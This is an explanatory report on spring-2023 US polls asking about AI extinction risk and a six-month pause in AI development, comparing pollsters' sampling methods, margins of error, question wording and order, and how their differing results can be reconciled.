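# Public opinion polls on AI extinction risk and a pause in AI development, spring 2023

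## The polls and how they were taken

In spring 2023, pollsters asked Americans several times within about nine weeks whether artificial intelligence (AI) might wipe out the human race and whether its developers should pause. Earlier surveys had covered such questions only occasionally. The answers varied widely. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, a report for the think tank Rethink Priorities, Elsey and Moss (2023) estimated that 4% of adults would pick AI from a short list as the most likely cause of human extinction. YouGov (2023), a polling company, found that 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Both figures come from April. Before comparing such results, it helps to know whom each pollster reached and how.

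### The events and the polls

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Reuters, in *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans*, later called it the fastest-growing application of all time. Monmouth University in New Jersey telephoned 805 adults between 26 and 30 January 2023, and 60% had already heard of ChatGPT or products like it.

In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter, usually called the pause letter. The signatories, including Elon Musk, asked AI laboratories to pause training for at least six months on any system more powerful than GPT-4, the model OpenAI had released that month. They warned of "profound risks to society and humanity", a phrase that YouGov copied into its first question about a pause.

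YouGov put that question to 20,810 adults on 3 April and published the answers the same day. It was the second of three questions, after one about machines overtaking human intelligence and before one about extinction. Critics in the press and on social media objected to the order and wording, so on 7 April YouGov polled a new sample of 1,000, changed the order and randomly assigned respondents one of three versions of the pause question. Elsey and Moss ran their own variations on YouGov's questions later that month.

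The polling company Ipsos finished a survey for Reuters on 15 May, the day before Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate panel and asked for regulation. Reuters published the results on 17 May, so readers saw them alongside news of the hearing, though respondents had answered before it took place. Quinnipiac University in Connecticut began telephoning on 18 May and released its poll on 24 May (Quinnipiac University, 2023).

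On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published the CAIS statement, a single sentence signed by prominent AI researchers and executives. It held that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", along with other threats to whole societies, such as nuclear war and pandemics. YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023) began polling the public about the statement on 1 June, and Rethink Priorities (2023) began on 2 June.

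This report includes Monmouth's January poll, which came before both appeals, because it measured opinion before the spring's publicity and can be compared with an earlier poll. It repeated a question about AI as a threat to the existence of the human race that Monmouth had first asked in April 2015. Monmouth published the results on 15 February, about five weeks before the pause letter. Elsey and Moss used the poll for comparison and borrowed some of its questions.

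| Poll | Field dates, 2023 | Sample | Method | Population | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University | 26–30 January | 805 | Live telephone, random sample | US adults | Monmouth University |
| YouGov | 3 April | 20,810 | Online | US adults | YouGov |
| YouGov | 7–11 April | 1,000 | Online, opt-in panel | US adult citizens | YouGov |
| Elsey and Moss | 14 April (or 21 April) | 2,444 | Online, volunteers on Prolific | US adults | Rethink Priorities |
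| Reuters/Ipsos | 9–15 May | 4,415 | Online, opt-in sources | US adults | Thomson Reuters |
| Quinnipiac | 18–22 May | 1,819 | Live telephone, random sample | US adults | Quinnipiac University |
| YouGov | 1–5 June | 2,000 | Online | US adult citizens | YouGov |
| Rethink Priorities | 2–3 June | 2,407 | Online, volunteers on Prolific | US adults | Rethink Priorities |

The think tank Rethink Priorities (2023) published two dates for its April poll. In the version of its report posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, the summary gives 14 April and the methods appendix gives 21 April. The PDF gives 14 April throughout, which is probably right. On either date, the fieldwork fell after YouGov's second poll and before Altman's testimony.

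Many other polls on AI from this half-year appear in AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list that had reached 45 entries by January 2024. Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023), for instance, covered 2,203 adults between 3 and 6 April, overlapping with the first YouGov poll.

The polls also differed in what came before the AI questions. Ipsos put its items in a long political questionnaire, after questions on the presidential race, abortion, guns and the Mexican border. Monmouth asked about human existence after other AI questions on jobs, student cheating and armed drones. People who took the Rethink Priorities surveys had signed up for "a survey about current attitudes" and learned the subject only after they started, which made it harder for people who strongly liked or disliked AI to select themselves into the sample.

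### Random samples and volunteers

For a probability sample, pollsters select people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population. AP-NORC (2023), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, used this method in a survey on 11–15 May, the same week as the Reuters/Ipsos poll. Its national list covers about 97% of households. Each household on the list has a known chance of selection, and recruiters contact those selected by mail, email, telephone and in person. The households missing from the list include those with only a post office box and some in newly built homes.

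People chosen at random may not answer, so even a poll of this kind needs weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. Random selection does keep the pollster's recruiting habits from affecting who is asked.

Monmouth and Quinnipiac conducted their polls by telephone. Monmouth's interviewers reached 281 people on landlines and 524 on cell phones. Most of the numbers came from random dialing, but 152 respondents came from a commercial list and 84 had taken part in earlier Monmouth polls. Monmouth weighted the results by region, age, education, gender and race. Quinnipiac used random digit dialing with live interviewers for its May poll, according to the release reprinted by Only in Bridgeport, a local Connecticut site.

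The online pollsters in the table mostly used opt-in panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to take surveys, usually for some reward. The pollster picks respondents from the pool. People who join may differ from everyone else in ways that affect their answers. For example, someone who regularly takes web surveys may well have come across ChatGPT earlier than most people.

YouGov's remedy is sample matching. For its second April poll, it drew a random sample of people from the American Community Survey, a very large Census Bureau survey, balancing it by gender, age, race, education, region and voter registration. YouGov did not contact these people but looked in its own panel for respondents who resembled them. APM Research Lab (2023), which used a YouGov sample that May, describes the sample as "matched down", meaning that YouGov collects more interviews than it needs and keeps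 the set that fits best. Weighting then reduces the remaining differences. In April YouGov weighted by demographic traits, by turnout and vote in 2020, and by the party each panelist had named before mid-March 2022, so that temporary changes in partisan mood would not skew the sample.

Ipsos' *2024 Primary, Debt Ceiling & Issues Survey* (2023) drew its 4,415 respondents from Ipsos' own panel, partners' panels and "river" sampling, which recruits people while they are browsing other websites. Ipsos set demographic targets in advance and weighted the results by gender, age, race, region, education and party. Ipsos' *Americans hold mixed opinions on AI* (2023), a poll of 1,008 adults in late April, instead used a panel that the company recruits by random selection.

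### From Prolific to the population

Rethink Priorities started with the least representative sample and did the most to correct it. It recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and offered £0.75 (about 93 cents) for five minutes' work. It set no quotas for age, sex or anything else. The April poll had 2,523 participants, and 2,444 remained after the researchers removed those who had not consented, had not finished or had failed either of two attention checks. Similar exclusions reduced the June sample from 2,503 to 2,407.

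Elsey and Moss used multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) to estimate national opinion from these volunteers' answers. They first ran a regression to estimate how each answer varies with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, along with the Republican share of the state's vote in 2020. "Multilevel" refers to how the regression handles small groups. If the sample includes only three older women without a degree in Wyoming, for example, the model pulls the estimate for that group toward the answers of similar people elsewhere.

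The second step throws away the sample's own mix of people and puts in the real one. The researchers divided the adult population into cells, one for each combination of traits, and took the size of each cell from the American Community Survey. The Census Bureau does not ask about party, so they estimated the party split within cells from a large 2020 election study. Then they predicted the answer for every cell and averaged, giving each cell its true weight:

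national estimate = Σ (people in cell × predicted share in cell) ÷ Σ (people in cell)

A simplified example with one trait shows how weighting can change a result. Suppose 60% of the volunteers have a four-year degree, and a policy is favored by 40% of graduates and 60% of everyone else. The raw result is 48% support (0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60). But only about 33% of American adults have such a degree, judging by Monmouth's weighted sample. Weighting the volunteers to match that share raises the estimate to about 53% (0.33 × 40 + 0.67 × 60), which changes minority support into majority support.

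All of this assumes that people on Prolific think about AI much as other people of the same age, education, party and so on do, which census data cannot check. Elsey and Moss tested one part of this assumption. They asked respondents how often they used the internet and reweighted the sample to give light users their proper share, and the results hardly changed. Where light users differed, they tended to worry about AI more. No web survey can reach the roughly 7% of adults who never go online, but leaving out a group of that size could shift a national figure by about seven points at most. Elsey and Moss concede that other recruitment biases may remain.

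### How much chance can explain

The margin of error is the range within which a result would vary 95% of the time from random sampling alone. For a simple random sample, it is largest when opinion splits evenly, when it equals 0.98 divided by the square root of the sample size. For 805 people, it is about 3.5 percentage points.

Monmouth reports a margin of error of 5.7 percentage points, compared with 3.45 for a simple random sample of the same size. The difference comes from weighting and a more complex sampling plan. Statisticians express it as a design effect, the factor by which these increase the variance of a result. Variance is proportional to the square of the margin, so Monmouth's design effect is (5.7 ÷ 3.45)², or about 2.7. This is a large loss of precision, since it makes the poll of 805 people only as precise as a simple random sample of roughly 300. A poll of 1,227 adults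 that SSRS ran for CNN (2023) in May 2023 had a design effect of 1.72.

The published margins of error are not directly comparable because the pollsters did not all calculate them the same way, so Monmouth's larger margin does not show that its poll was the least precise. Quinnipiac's 2.3 points for 1,819 adults is what the simple formula gives, with nothing added for the design effect of weighting. For a poll that October, Quinnipiac University (2023) gave margins of 2.4 points without the design effect and 2.9 with it. A similar correction would raise the May margin to about 2.8. By June 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) was including the design effect in its headline margin.

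Survey researchers disagree about whether to report a margin of error for opt-in samples. Ipsos says margins of error are "not applicable" to such polls and instead reports a credibility interval, a measure of precision based on a statistical model rather than random selection. APM Research Lab maintains that the usual calculation, adjusted for the design effect, also works for YouGov's samples. YouGov reports a margin of about 3 points for its second April poll and 2.6 points for its June poll. Rethink Priorities gives no single figure because MRP produces a separate range for each estimate.

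Ipsos reports an interval of 1.8 points, which matches the figure for 4,415 people after allowing for the stated design effect of 1.5. It also reports an "adjusted" interval of 3.3 points, which equals 1.8 plus 1.5. A design effect multiplies the variance and should not be added to a margin, so 1.8 is the number to use.

YouGov's poll of 3 April had a sample of 20,810 people. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.7 points, but a larger sample reduces only the error that comes from chance. If a panel attracts an unrepresentative mix of people, drawing more respondents from it does not correct the bias.

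The 4% from Elsey and Moss is 42 points below the 46% who told YouGov (2023) on 3 April that they were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. Sampling error cannot explain a gap that large. Margins of error combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so even if both polls were as imprecise as Monmouth's, which overstates their imprecision, chance would account for a difference of only about 8 points.

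The April survey by Elsey and Moss all but rules out an unrepresentative panel as the main explanation. They estimated that 4% of adults would name AI as the most likely cause of extinction and that 51% would support a pause. Both estimates came from the same 2,444 people, answering on the same website in the same five minutes.

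## Questions about a six-month pause

In its poll of 3 April, YouGov (2023) introduced the pause letter as an appeal from "more than 1,000 technology leaders" and cited their fears. It then asked respondents whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Of those polled, 69% supported a pause (41% strongly and 28% somewhat), 13% opposed it, and 18% were unsure.

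One objection to this wording was that it cited a thousand experts and their fears but no critics, so someone who had never thought about the matter might well defer to the experts. AI Impacts gave a similar warning about the result in its list of surveys, noting that respondents had just read "a pro-pause message".

### YouGov's wording experiment

YouGov's second April poll included a split-ballot experiment, which randomly assigned about 333 respondents to each of three wordings. The first did not mention the letter. The second was the wording from 3 April. The third, a balanced wording, added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with "enormous social and economic benefits".

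Support was 57% and opposition 22% with the bare question, 61% and 19% with the original wording, and 60% and 20% with the balanced wording. YouGov concluded that wording "seems to have little effect here, at least for the wording tested".

Other summaries give slightly different numbers, probably because of rounding. AI Impacts lists 58% support and 23% opposition for the bare question, and Elsey and Moss put opposition under the balanced wording at 21%. A topline, the pollster's published list of questions and overall percentages, usually shows strong and lukewarm support separately. If the true shares are 29.6% and 27.6%, the topline shows 30% and 28%, which add up to 58%, though the true total rounds to 57%.

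A more serious problem is the size of the groups. For two groups of 333 with support near 60%, the margin of error on the difference between them is

1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 ÷ 333 + 0.61 × 0.39 ÷ 333) ≈ 7.5 percentage points

The original wording drew 4 points more support than the bare question, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 3 or 4 points to a gain of 11 or 12. This calculation ignores weighting, which would widen the range. If citing the thousand leaders really added 4 points, an experiment of this size had less than a one-in-five chance of detecting it. YouGov would have had an 80% chance of a clear result only if the effect were about 11 points.

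The experiment makes a very large wording effect unlikely, but its results are consistent with either a modest effect or none. YouGov could have told these apart by splitting its 20,810 respondents on 3 April among the three versions, which would have reduced the margin of error on the difference to under 2 points.

Two features of the experiment may also have made the versions more alike than they look. All the respondents, including those who saw the bare question, had just answered questions about whether AI and eight other threats might end the human race, so AI's dangers were already on their minds. The balanced wording was also uneven, because it set more than a thousand "technology leaders" against unnamed "critics", and respondents may have given the critics less weight.

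### Why support fell from 69% to 61%

With the original wording, support fell from 69% on 3 April to 61% the following week. Opposition rose from 13% to 19%, so most of the drop in support was matched by a rise in opposition rather than in uncertainty.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 8-point gap, though it may have contributed a few points. The first poll was so large that nearly all the sampling error comes from the 333 people in the second. The margin of error on the difference is between 5 and 6 points, or slightly more after weighting, and a gap of 8 points would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred.

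The change in who was polled matters even less. YouGov polled all adults on 3 April and only citizens afterward. Even if support among citizens had been 61% all along and every noncitizen supported a pause, noncitizens would have to make up a fifth of all adults to raise the total to 69%. Their actual share is less than half that.

Timing is more plausible, since the letter was fresh news on 3 April and its critics had more of a hearing a week later. But if support was fading, it stopped fading quickly. YouGov asked the bare question again on 1–5 June and found 56% support and 20% opposition, almost the same as in April, even though the June respondents had just been asked about the CAIS statement. A repeat in late August, listed by AI Impacts, came out at 58% to 19%. (An AI Impacts blog post from that September misprints this result as 58% *strong* support. The correct figure is 36%.)

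Morning Consult's poll also helps check whether timing affected the results, because it asked about "a pause on the development of advanced AI" on 3–6 April, when the letter was just as recent. It found 56% support and 21% opposition, with 23% giving no opinion. Respondents had read in an earlier question that Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak were among those calling for a pause. Even so, support was 13 points below YouGov's figure from the same week and close to the later result from the bare question.

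The remaining possible explanations for the drop in support are the preceding questions and the makeup of the samples. On 3 April, respondents answered the pause question right after the one about machines overtaking human intelligence. Later respondents had first gone through a long list of possible catastrophes, and AI may have seemed less exceptional beside nuclear war. The list may instead have made them more anxious and raised support, in which case something else must account for an even larger drop. Nobody randomized the order of the questions, so the polls cannot show what effect it had.

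The mention of a thousand technology leaders doesn't account for the whole 12-point gap between the 69% and the 57% for the bare question. In the experiment, the wording made a difference of about 4 points, give or take 7.5. The other 8 points are the difference between two polls that used the same words.

### A version with a neutral option

Elsey and Moss changed the question further in their April survey because they worried about demand effects, which occur when a question hints at the answer the researcher wants. Respondents read that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that "other technology leaders" disagreed, which put people of the same standing on both sides. Respondents could also choose a neutral answer. Elsey and Moss estimated that 51% of adults would support a pause, 25% would oppose it, 20% would be neutral and 4% would not know.

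This was the lowest support that spring, and the neutral option seems the obvious reason. One way to check is to exclude neutral and unsure respondents and calculate support as a share of the rest. For 3 April, that gives 69 ÷ (69 + 13), or 84%.

| Poll, 2023 | What respondents read | Support | Oppose | Neutral or unsure | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | Leaders in favor | 69% | 13% | 18% | 84% |
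| YouGov, 7–11 April | No arguments | 57% | 22% | 21% | 72% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Leaders in favor | 61% | 19% | 20% | 76% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Leaders in favor, critics against | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| Morning Consult, 3–6 April | Musk and Wozniak's call, in an earlier question | 56% | 21% | 23% | 73% |
| Elsey and Moss, April | Leaders on both sides | 51% | 25% | 24% | 67% |
| YouGov, 1–5 June | No arguments | 56% | 20% | 23% | 74% |

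Excluding neutral and unsure respondents barely narrows the range of support. The published results run from 51% to 69%, a gap of 18 points, and the recalculated ones run from 67% to 84%, a gap of 17. The share of neutral and unsure respondents in Elsey and Moss's survey was only 6 points higher than the 18% in YouGov's 3 April poll. If it had also been 18%, and the other respondents had split the same way, support would have been about 55%, so the difference in neutral and unsure answers explains about 4 of the 18 points.

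Most people who chose "neutral" would probably have said "not sure" to YouGov, which had no middle answer. A neutral option also cannot explain why opposition was 5 points higher than under YouGov's balanced wording. Elsey and Moss suggest that their more neutral framing lowered support, and giving opponents equal standing may well have done so. But they also used a different website and weighting method, and did not randomly assign respondents to their wording or YouGov's.

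Every version still found at least twice as many supporters as opponents. That lead is much better established than any particular percentage.

### Who supported a pause

Two of the polls published detailed breakdowns. The table gives support first and opposition second, in percent.

| Group | Morning Consult, April | YouGov, June |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 61–23 | 53–27 |
| Women | 51–19 | 59–14 |
| Youngest adults (18–34 in April, 18–29 in June) | 49–30 | 47–29 |
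| 65 and over | 67–12 | 61–11 |
| Democrats | 58–23 | 53–24 |
| Independents | 48–22 | 54–20 |
| Republicans | 61–17 | 63–18 |

Support for a pause varied most clearly with age. Older people favored one by five or six to one, compared with less than two to one among young adults. Elsey and Moss also found the most support in their oldest group. Morning Consult's 251 Generation Z respondents were evenly split, at 37% to 38%. Older people were also the least worried about AI ending the human race, so it is hard to interpret support for a pause as fear of extinction.

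The polls seem to conflict on whether men or women were more supportive of a pause. Morning Consult found more support among men, but 30% of the women in its poll gave no opinion, compared with 16% of the men. Among those who took a side, support was 73% for both sexes. YouGov's June poll and Elsey and Moss found more support among women. In the YouGov poll, 81% of the women who took a side supported a pause, compared with 66% of the men. Elsey and Moss estimated that opposition was about one and a half times as common among men as among women.

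Party made little difference. Republicans were slightly more favorable than Democrats in both breakdowns, and Elsey and Moss found no partisan difference, although Democrats in their survey were more supportive of a federal agency to regulate AI. Elsey and Moss suggested that people may have pictured the laboratories pausing voluntarily, without government involvement.

People who used AI were more likely both to support a pause and to oppose one. Morning Consult found that 64% of those who used it at least weekly supported a pause and 28% opposed it. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 52% supported a pause, 18% opposed it, and 30% had no opinion. YouGov found a similar pattern in its April experiment.

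Elsey and Moss also examined which other beliefs were associated with support for a pause, holding age, sex, party and similar traits constant. People were more likely to support a pause if they worried more about AI, expected more harm from it or thought extinction within 50 years more likely. Opposition was especially common among those who clearly expected AI to do more good than harm.

### What the questions left open

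YouGov asked only about pausing "some kinds of AI development", whereas the pause letter specified the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. People who saw the bare version of the question had no indication of which kinds it meant, so one respondent might have been thinking of chatbots and another of armed drones or face recognition. It was also unclear what would happen after the six months.

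YouGov also did not specify who would enforce a pause. In July the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors caution, asked 1,001 voters about "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research". According to AI Impacts, 49% were in favor and 25% against. In the same survey, 72% wanted to slow AI down and 12% wanted to speed it up. Slowing AI down in general was far more popular than a specific legal measure, even though the survey's sponsor would have welcomed support for both.

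Pollsters hardly mentioned the downsides of a pause. YouGov mentioned the possible benefits of AI research in its balanced wording, but did not mention jobs or foreign competitors in any version. In a later Fox News poll that did raise competition, 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach to AI, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). This is strong support for caution, but a "careful approach" does not require anyone to stop work.

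Because so much was unspecified, some of the answers were probably non-attitudes, opinions made up on the spot in response to a pollster's question. Elsey and Moss raise this possibility about their own survey, since the subject was new to most respondents. Morning Consult's results also suggest it. When Morning Consult asked about an international agreement on the use of AI, a very different policy from a pause, the answers were nearly identical: 59% support, 19% opposition and 23% with no opinion. Many people may have been expressing a real but general wish for restraint, rather than a judgment about six months without training large models.

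### Slowing AI and stopping it

Support for slowing AI development looked weaker when people could choose to keep the current pace. Public First (2023), a British research company, surveyed 2,052 American adults online in a poll that AI Impacts dates to 19 March, just before the pause letter. In that poll, 33% wanted to slow AI development, 39% wanted it to continue at about the same pace, and 11% wanted to accelerate it. That same month, Data for Progress gave likely voters arguments for and against slowing AI, and 56% agreed with the case for slowing and 35% with the case against. The two polls differed in both their samples and their answer options, and people with no strong view could easily settle on "the same pace" in the Public First poll.

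In Public First's survey, 24% called banning new research into AI a good idea and 48% called it a bad one. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of the year's polls, concluded that most people supported a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI.

By 2026 fewer people chose the middle option. In February, 19% thought the pace of AI was about right, 63% thought it too fast and 2% too slow, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported similar results from an AP-NORC poll that October, with 64% saying too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. The change since 2023 is hard to measure because these polls asked people to judge the pace, whereas Public First asked what should be done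 about it. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose slowing it, for instance out of concern about China.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which published the pause letter, surveyed adults about a stricter pause with no six-month limit. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. The institute has an interest in the answer, so the result calls for some caution. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September 2026 poll, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

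## Questions about extinction and the threat to humanity

Pollsters asked for different kinds of judgment about AI's threat to humanity, whereas the questions about a pause all described roughly the same policy. Some asked how worried people were and others asked how likely extinction was, while Ipsos presented a statement and Quinnipiac offered a choice between danger and benefit. The share giving the alarmed answer ranged from 9% to 61%.

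| Measure | Poll, 2023 | What respondents were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry | Monmouth University, January | How worried they were that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race" | 55% very or somewhat worried |
| Worry | YouGov, both April polls | How concerned they were that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
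| Agreement | Reuters/Ipsos, May | Whether AI could put humankind's future at risk | 61% agree, 22% disagree, 17% unsure |
| Agreement | Rethink Priorities, June | The CAIS statement | 59% agree, 26% disagree |
| Agreement | YouGov, June | The CAIS statement | 55% agree, 18% disagree |
| Forced choice | Quinnipiac, May | Whether AI endangers humanity or will benefit it | 54% danger, 31% benefit |
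| Likelihood | YouGov, 7–11 April | How likely AI is to end the human race, with no time limit | 44% at least somewhat likely |
| Likelihood | Rethink Priorities, April | How likely AI is to cause extinction within 10 and 50 years | 9% and 22% at least moderately likely |
| Percentage | Public First, March | The risk of extinction from AI within a hundred years, from six options | Median 1% |
| Percentage | Rethink Priorities, June | The chance of extinction from AI by 2100, as any percentage | Median 15% |

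### Worry and concern

Monmouth asked about a less extreme outcome than YouGov did. A person can worry that AI could eventually threaten human existence without expecting it to end the human race. This may help explain why Monmouth's figure was 9 points higher.

Part of the difference between the two polls probably also comes from how they treated undecided people. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) found that 19% of respondents were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, while 40% chose the two lower answers and 13% were unsure. Monmouth's interviewers recorded "don't know" only when someone volunteered it, and almost nobody did. Leaving out YouGov's unsure respondents raises the concerned share from 46% to 53%, close to Monmouth's 55%.

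The share of people who were worried rose from 44% in 2015, when Monmouth first asked its question, to 55% in 2023. The share who were "very worried" rose from 16% to 25%, and the share "not at all worried" fell from 27% to 16%. Chance is unlikely to explain the 11-point rise in worry. Even if the 2015 poll was as imprecise for its size as the 2023 one, the margin of error on the difference would be 7 or 8 points. The 2023 sample also wasn't gloomier about AI in general, since answers about jobs, quality of life and overall harm barely changed. Monmouth also found that people who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried as those who had heard little, so the growth in AI news isn't an obvious explanation.

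The word "concerned" is ambiguous. Rethink Priorities pointed out that respondents might be reporting how likely they thought extinction was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt about it. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is tiny could still answer "very concerned" because it would be terrible.

In Public First's survey, 56% of respondents were worried about dangers from AI over the next fifty years, but only half as many, 28%, saw a real risk that AI would lead to a breakdown of civilization in that time.

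### YouGov's redesigned poll

Respondents on 3 April read about "profound risks to society and humanity" in the question on a pause before they reached the extinction question. This could have affected their answers (an order effect). The extinction question also presupposed that AI could end the human race.

For its poll of 7–11 April, YouGov dropped the question about machines overtaking human intelligence and moved the pause question to after the extinction questions. It first asked how likely the human race was to end, from any cause, within 10, 100, 1,000 and a million years, and how concerned people were about that. It then asked about nine possible causes, including AI, nuclear weapons, asteroids and an alien invasion. In a screening question, people could say that it was impossible for AI to end humanity, and YouGov asked only the others how concerned they were about AI doing so.

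Again, 46% were concerned, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. YouGov said that Conjointly, another survey company, had asked the same question and got similar results. The 10% of respondents who called extinction by AI impossible did not see the question about concern. Among those who did, about 51% were concerned (46 ÷ 90).

The margin of error on the difference between the two polls is about 3 points, so the changes together had little effect. Individual changes could still have had effects that canceled out. For example, removing the earlier warning about AI would tend to lower concern, while a long list of catastrophes might raise it.

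The share of respondents who were concerned stayed at 46% between the two polls, but by AI Impacts' count the share who were not concerned rose from 40% to 47%, and fewer people were undecided. The "not concerned" group presumably includes those who answered "impossible".

Support for a pause fell by 8 points between these two polls, even though the wording was identical. Concern about extinction held steady, so the drop probably wasn't due to a loss of fear.

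### More concern about one cause than about all of them

Before naming any causes, YouGov asked about human extinction in general, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. It is strange that AI alone drew more concern, because extinction by AI is only one of the ways in which humanity could end. In terms of probability:

P(humanity ends because of AI) ≤ P(humanity ends from any cause)

YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. On this reading, naming a cause makes people more likely to express concern because it gives them something definite to picture.

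The 3-point gap for AI could be chance, but other results from the poll leave little doubt about the pattern. Two-thirds of respondents were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity. Only 17% were not concerned about any of the nine causes, so 83% were concerned about at least one. Since 43% were concerned about extinction in general, at least 40% were concerned about a specific cause of human extinction but did not say they were concerned about extinction itself.

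However, the conjunction fallacy is strictly an error about probability, and these questions measured concern. Some respondents may have been reacting to nuclear war itself, which is frightening whether or not anyone survives. Similarly, answers to a question about AI ending humanity may reflect fears of job losses or military robots. The 46% figure therefore probably includes people who would not have mentioned extinction unprompted.

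### Agreeing with a statement

Reuters' story on the 61% does not quote the statement that respondents saw. AI Impacts quotes Ipsos' paraphrase, in which AI's uncontrollable effects "could be so harmful that it would risk humankind's future". If the original was similar, it was easy to agree with, because "could" covers even a 1% risk and the statement assumed that some effects would be uncontrollable.

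Questions in this format are also prone to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. The neighboring items in Ipsos' summary were also mostly negative about AI, such as one in which 67% agreed that AI would have unpredictable consequences beyond human control. Acquiescence would have raised all such results, and Ipsos could have measured it by giving half the sample an opposite statement.

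Respondents' tendency to agree with survey statements probably does not explain the whole majority who said AI could threaten humankind. In another Ipsos poll, in late April, respondents split 39% to 39% on whether AI would create new jobs to make up for those lost, so people were willing to reject a claim about AI. Reuters also reported that 70% of Donald Trump's 2020 voters agreed that AI could threaten humankind, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's.

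Questions about the CAIS statement measure whether people think reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A person could agree while thinking extinction very unlikely, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Rethink Priorities cautioned that people who agree with the statement may not support specific policies that would give AI the same priority as pandemics or nuclear weapons.

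Rethink Priorities asked its June respondents whether they agreed with the statement and whether they supported it. It varied which question came first and randomized whether the answers ran from positive to negative or the reverse. The choice of verb made little difference, as 59% agreed with the statement and 58% supported it, while 26% disagreed and 22% opposed it. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey presents, could still have affected both results, since both questions asked people to endorse the same sentence.

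YouGov found lower overall agreement, at 55%, but 27% of its respondents were unsure, whereas 12% of Rethink Priorities' respondents were neutral on the agreement question. Among people who took a side, agreement was higher in YouGov's poll (75%) than in Rethink Priorities' (69%).

Quinnipiac asked whether AI would threaten humanity or help it. According to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023), 54% said it would threaten humanity and 31% said it would help. Many people presumably expect some of both, but they had to pick one or give no answer. A threat to humanity also need not mean extinction, so the 54% is not an estimate of how many Americans expected or feared extinction.

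### How likely, and by when

In YouGov's poll, 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to end humanity, including 17% who thought it very likely. YouGov gave no time limit, so respondents could have been thinking of the next decade or the distant future. In its April survey, Rethink Priorities asked each respondent about two periods, and the share answering "moderately likely" or higher rose from 9% for 10 years to 22% for 50. The share also rose with the length of the period when YouGov asked about extinction from any cause, from 18% who thought it at least somewhat likely within ten years to 51% within a thousand.

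The different answer scales may explain some of the remaining gap between 22% and 44%. Rethink Priorities offered "only slightly likely" as a step below "moderately likely". Someone who thought extinction possible but improbable might choose that answer, which is not counted in the 22%, yet choose "somewhat likely" on YouGov's scale, which is counted in the 44%. No pollster tested the two scales on comparable groups, so the separate effects of scale and time limit are unknown.

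Rethink Priorities also checked whether respondents were hiding their views by asking them what percentage of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years. People who are embarrassed to predict extinction may still be willing to say that others expect it. The median estimate was 13% and the mean was 18%, both higher than the 9% of respondents who said they held this view themselves. Respondents may have slightly understated their own fears, or they may have overestimated other people's.

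### One set of answers, three summaries

In June, Rethink Priorities asked for the chance, as a percentage, that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean estimate was 26%, the median was 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%. An invented group of ten people shows how all three can be true:

0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 33, 50, 60, 80

The answers add up to 260, so the mean is 26%. The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, 10 and 20, which is 15%. The most common answer, or mode, is 1%. Six of the ten people answered below the mean, because a few high answers raise it. If the last person had answered 100 instead of 80, the mean would rise to 28%, while the median and mode would stay the same.

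Americans put the risk of extinction from AI at 26% on average, but their most common estimate was 1%. Headlines reporting only one or the other would give readers very different impressions. Rethink Priorities recommended showing the full spread of answers. It estimated that 13% of adults would put the chance at exactly zero, and it doubted that everyone who gave a percentage understood what it implied.

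Public First's respondents could not enter their own number. Public First asked how great the danger was of advanced AI wiping out the human race within a century, and gave six options:

| Risk | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 11% |
| 1 in 10 | 12% |
| 1 in 2 | 7% |
| More than 1 in 2 | 7% |
| Don't know | 28% |

Of those who chose a number, 48% picked one of the two lowest options and 63% picked one of the three lowest. The median is therefore 1%, compared with 15% in Rethink Priorities' survey, even though the periods are similar.

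Half the options on Public First's list were 1% or lower, and people with no firm view may take the options as a guide to what is a sensible answer. The list also skipped from 10% to 50%, so anyone who thought the risk was 20% had to round to one of those. But rounding alone can't explain the median of 1%. Half of Rethink Priorities' respondents gave about 15% or more and would presumably have chosen 10% or higher on Public First's list, but only 37% of Public First's respondents who gave a number chose 10% or higher.

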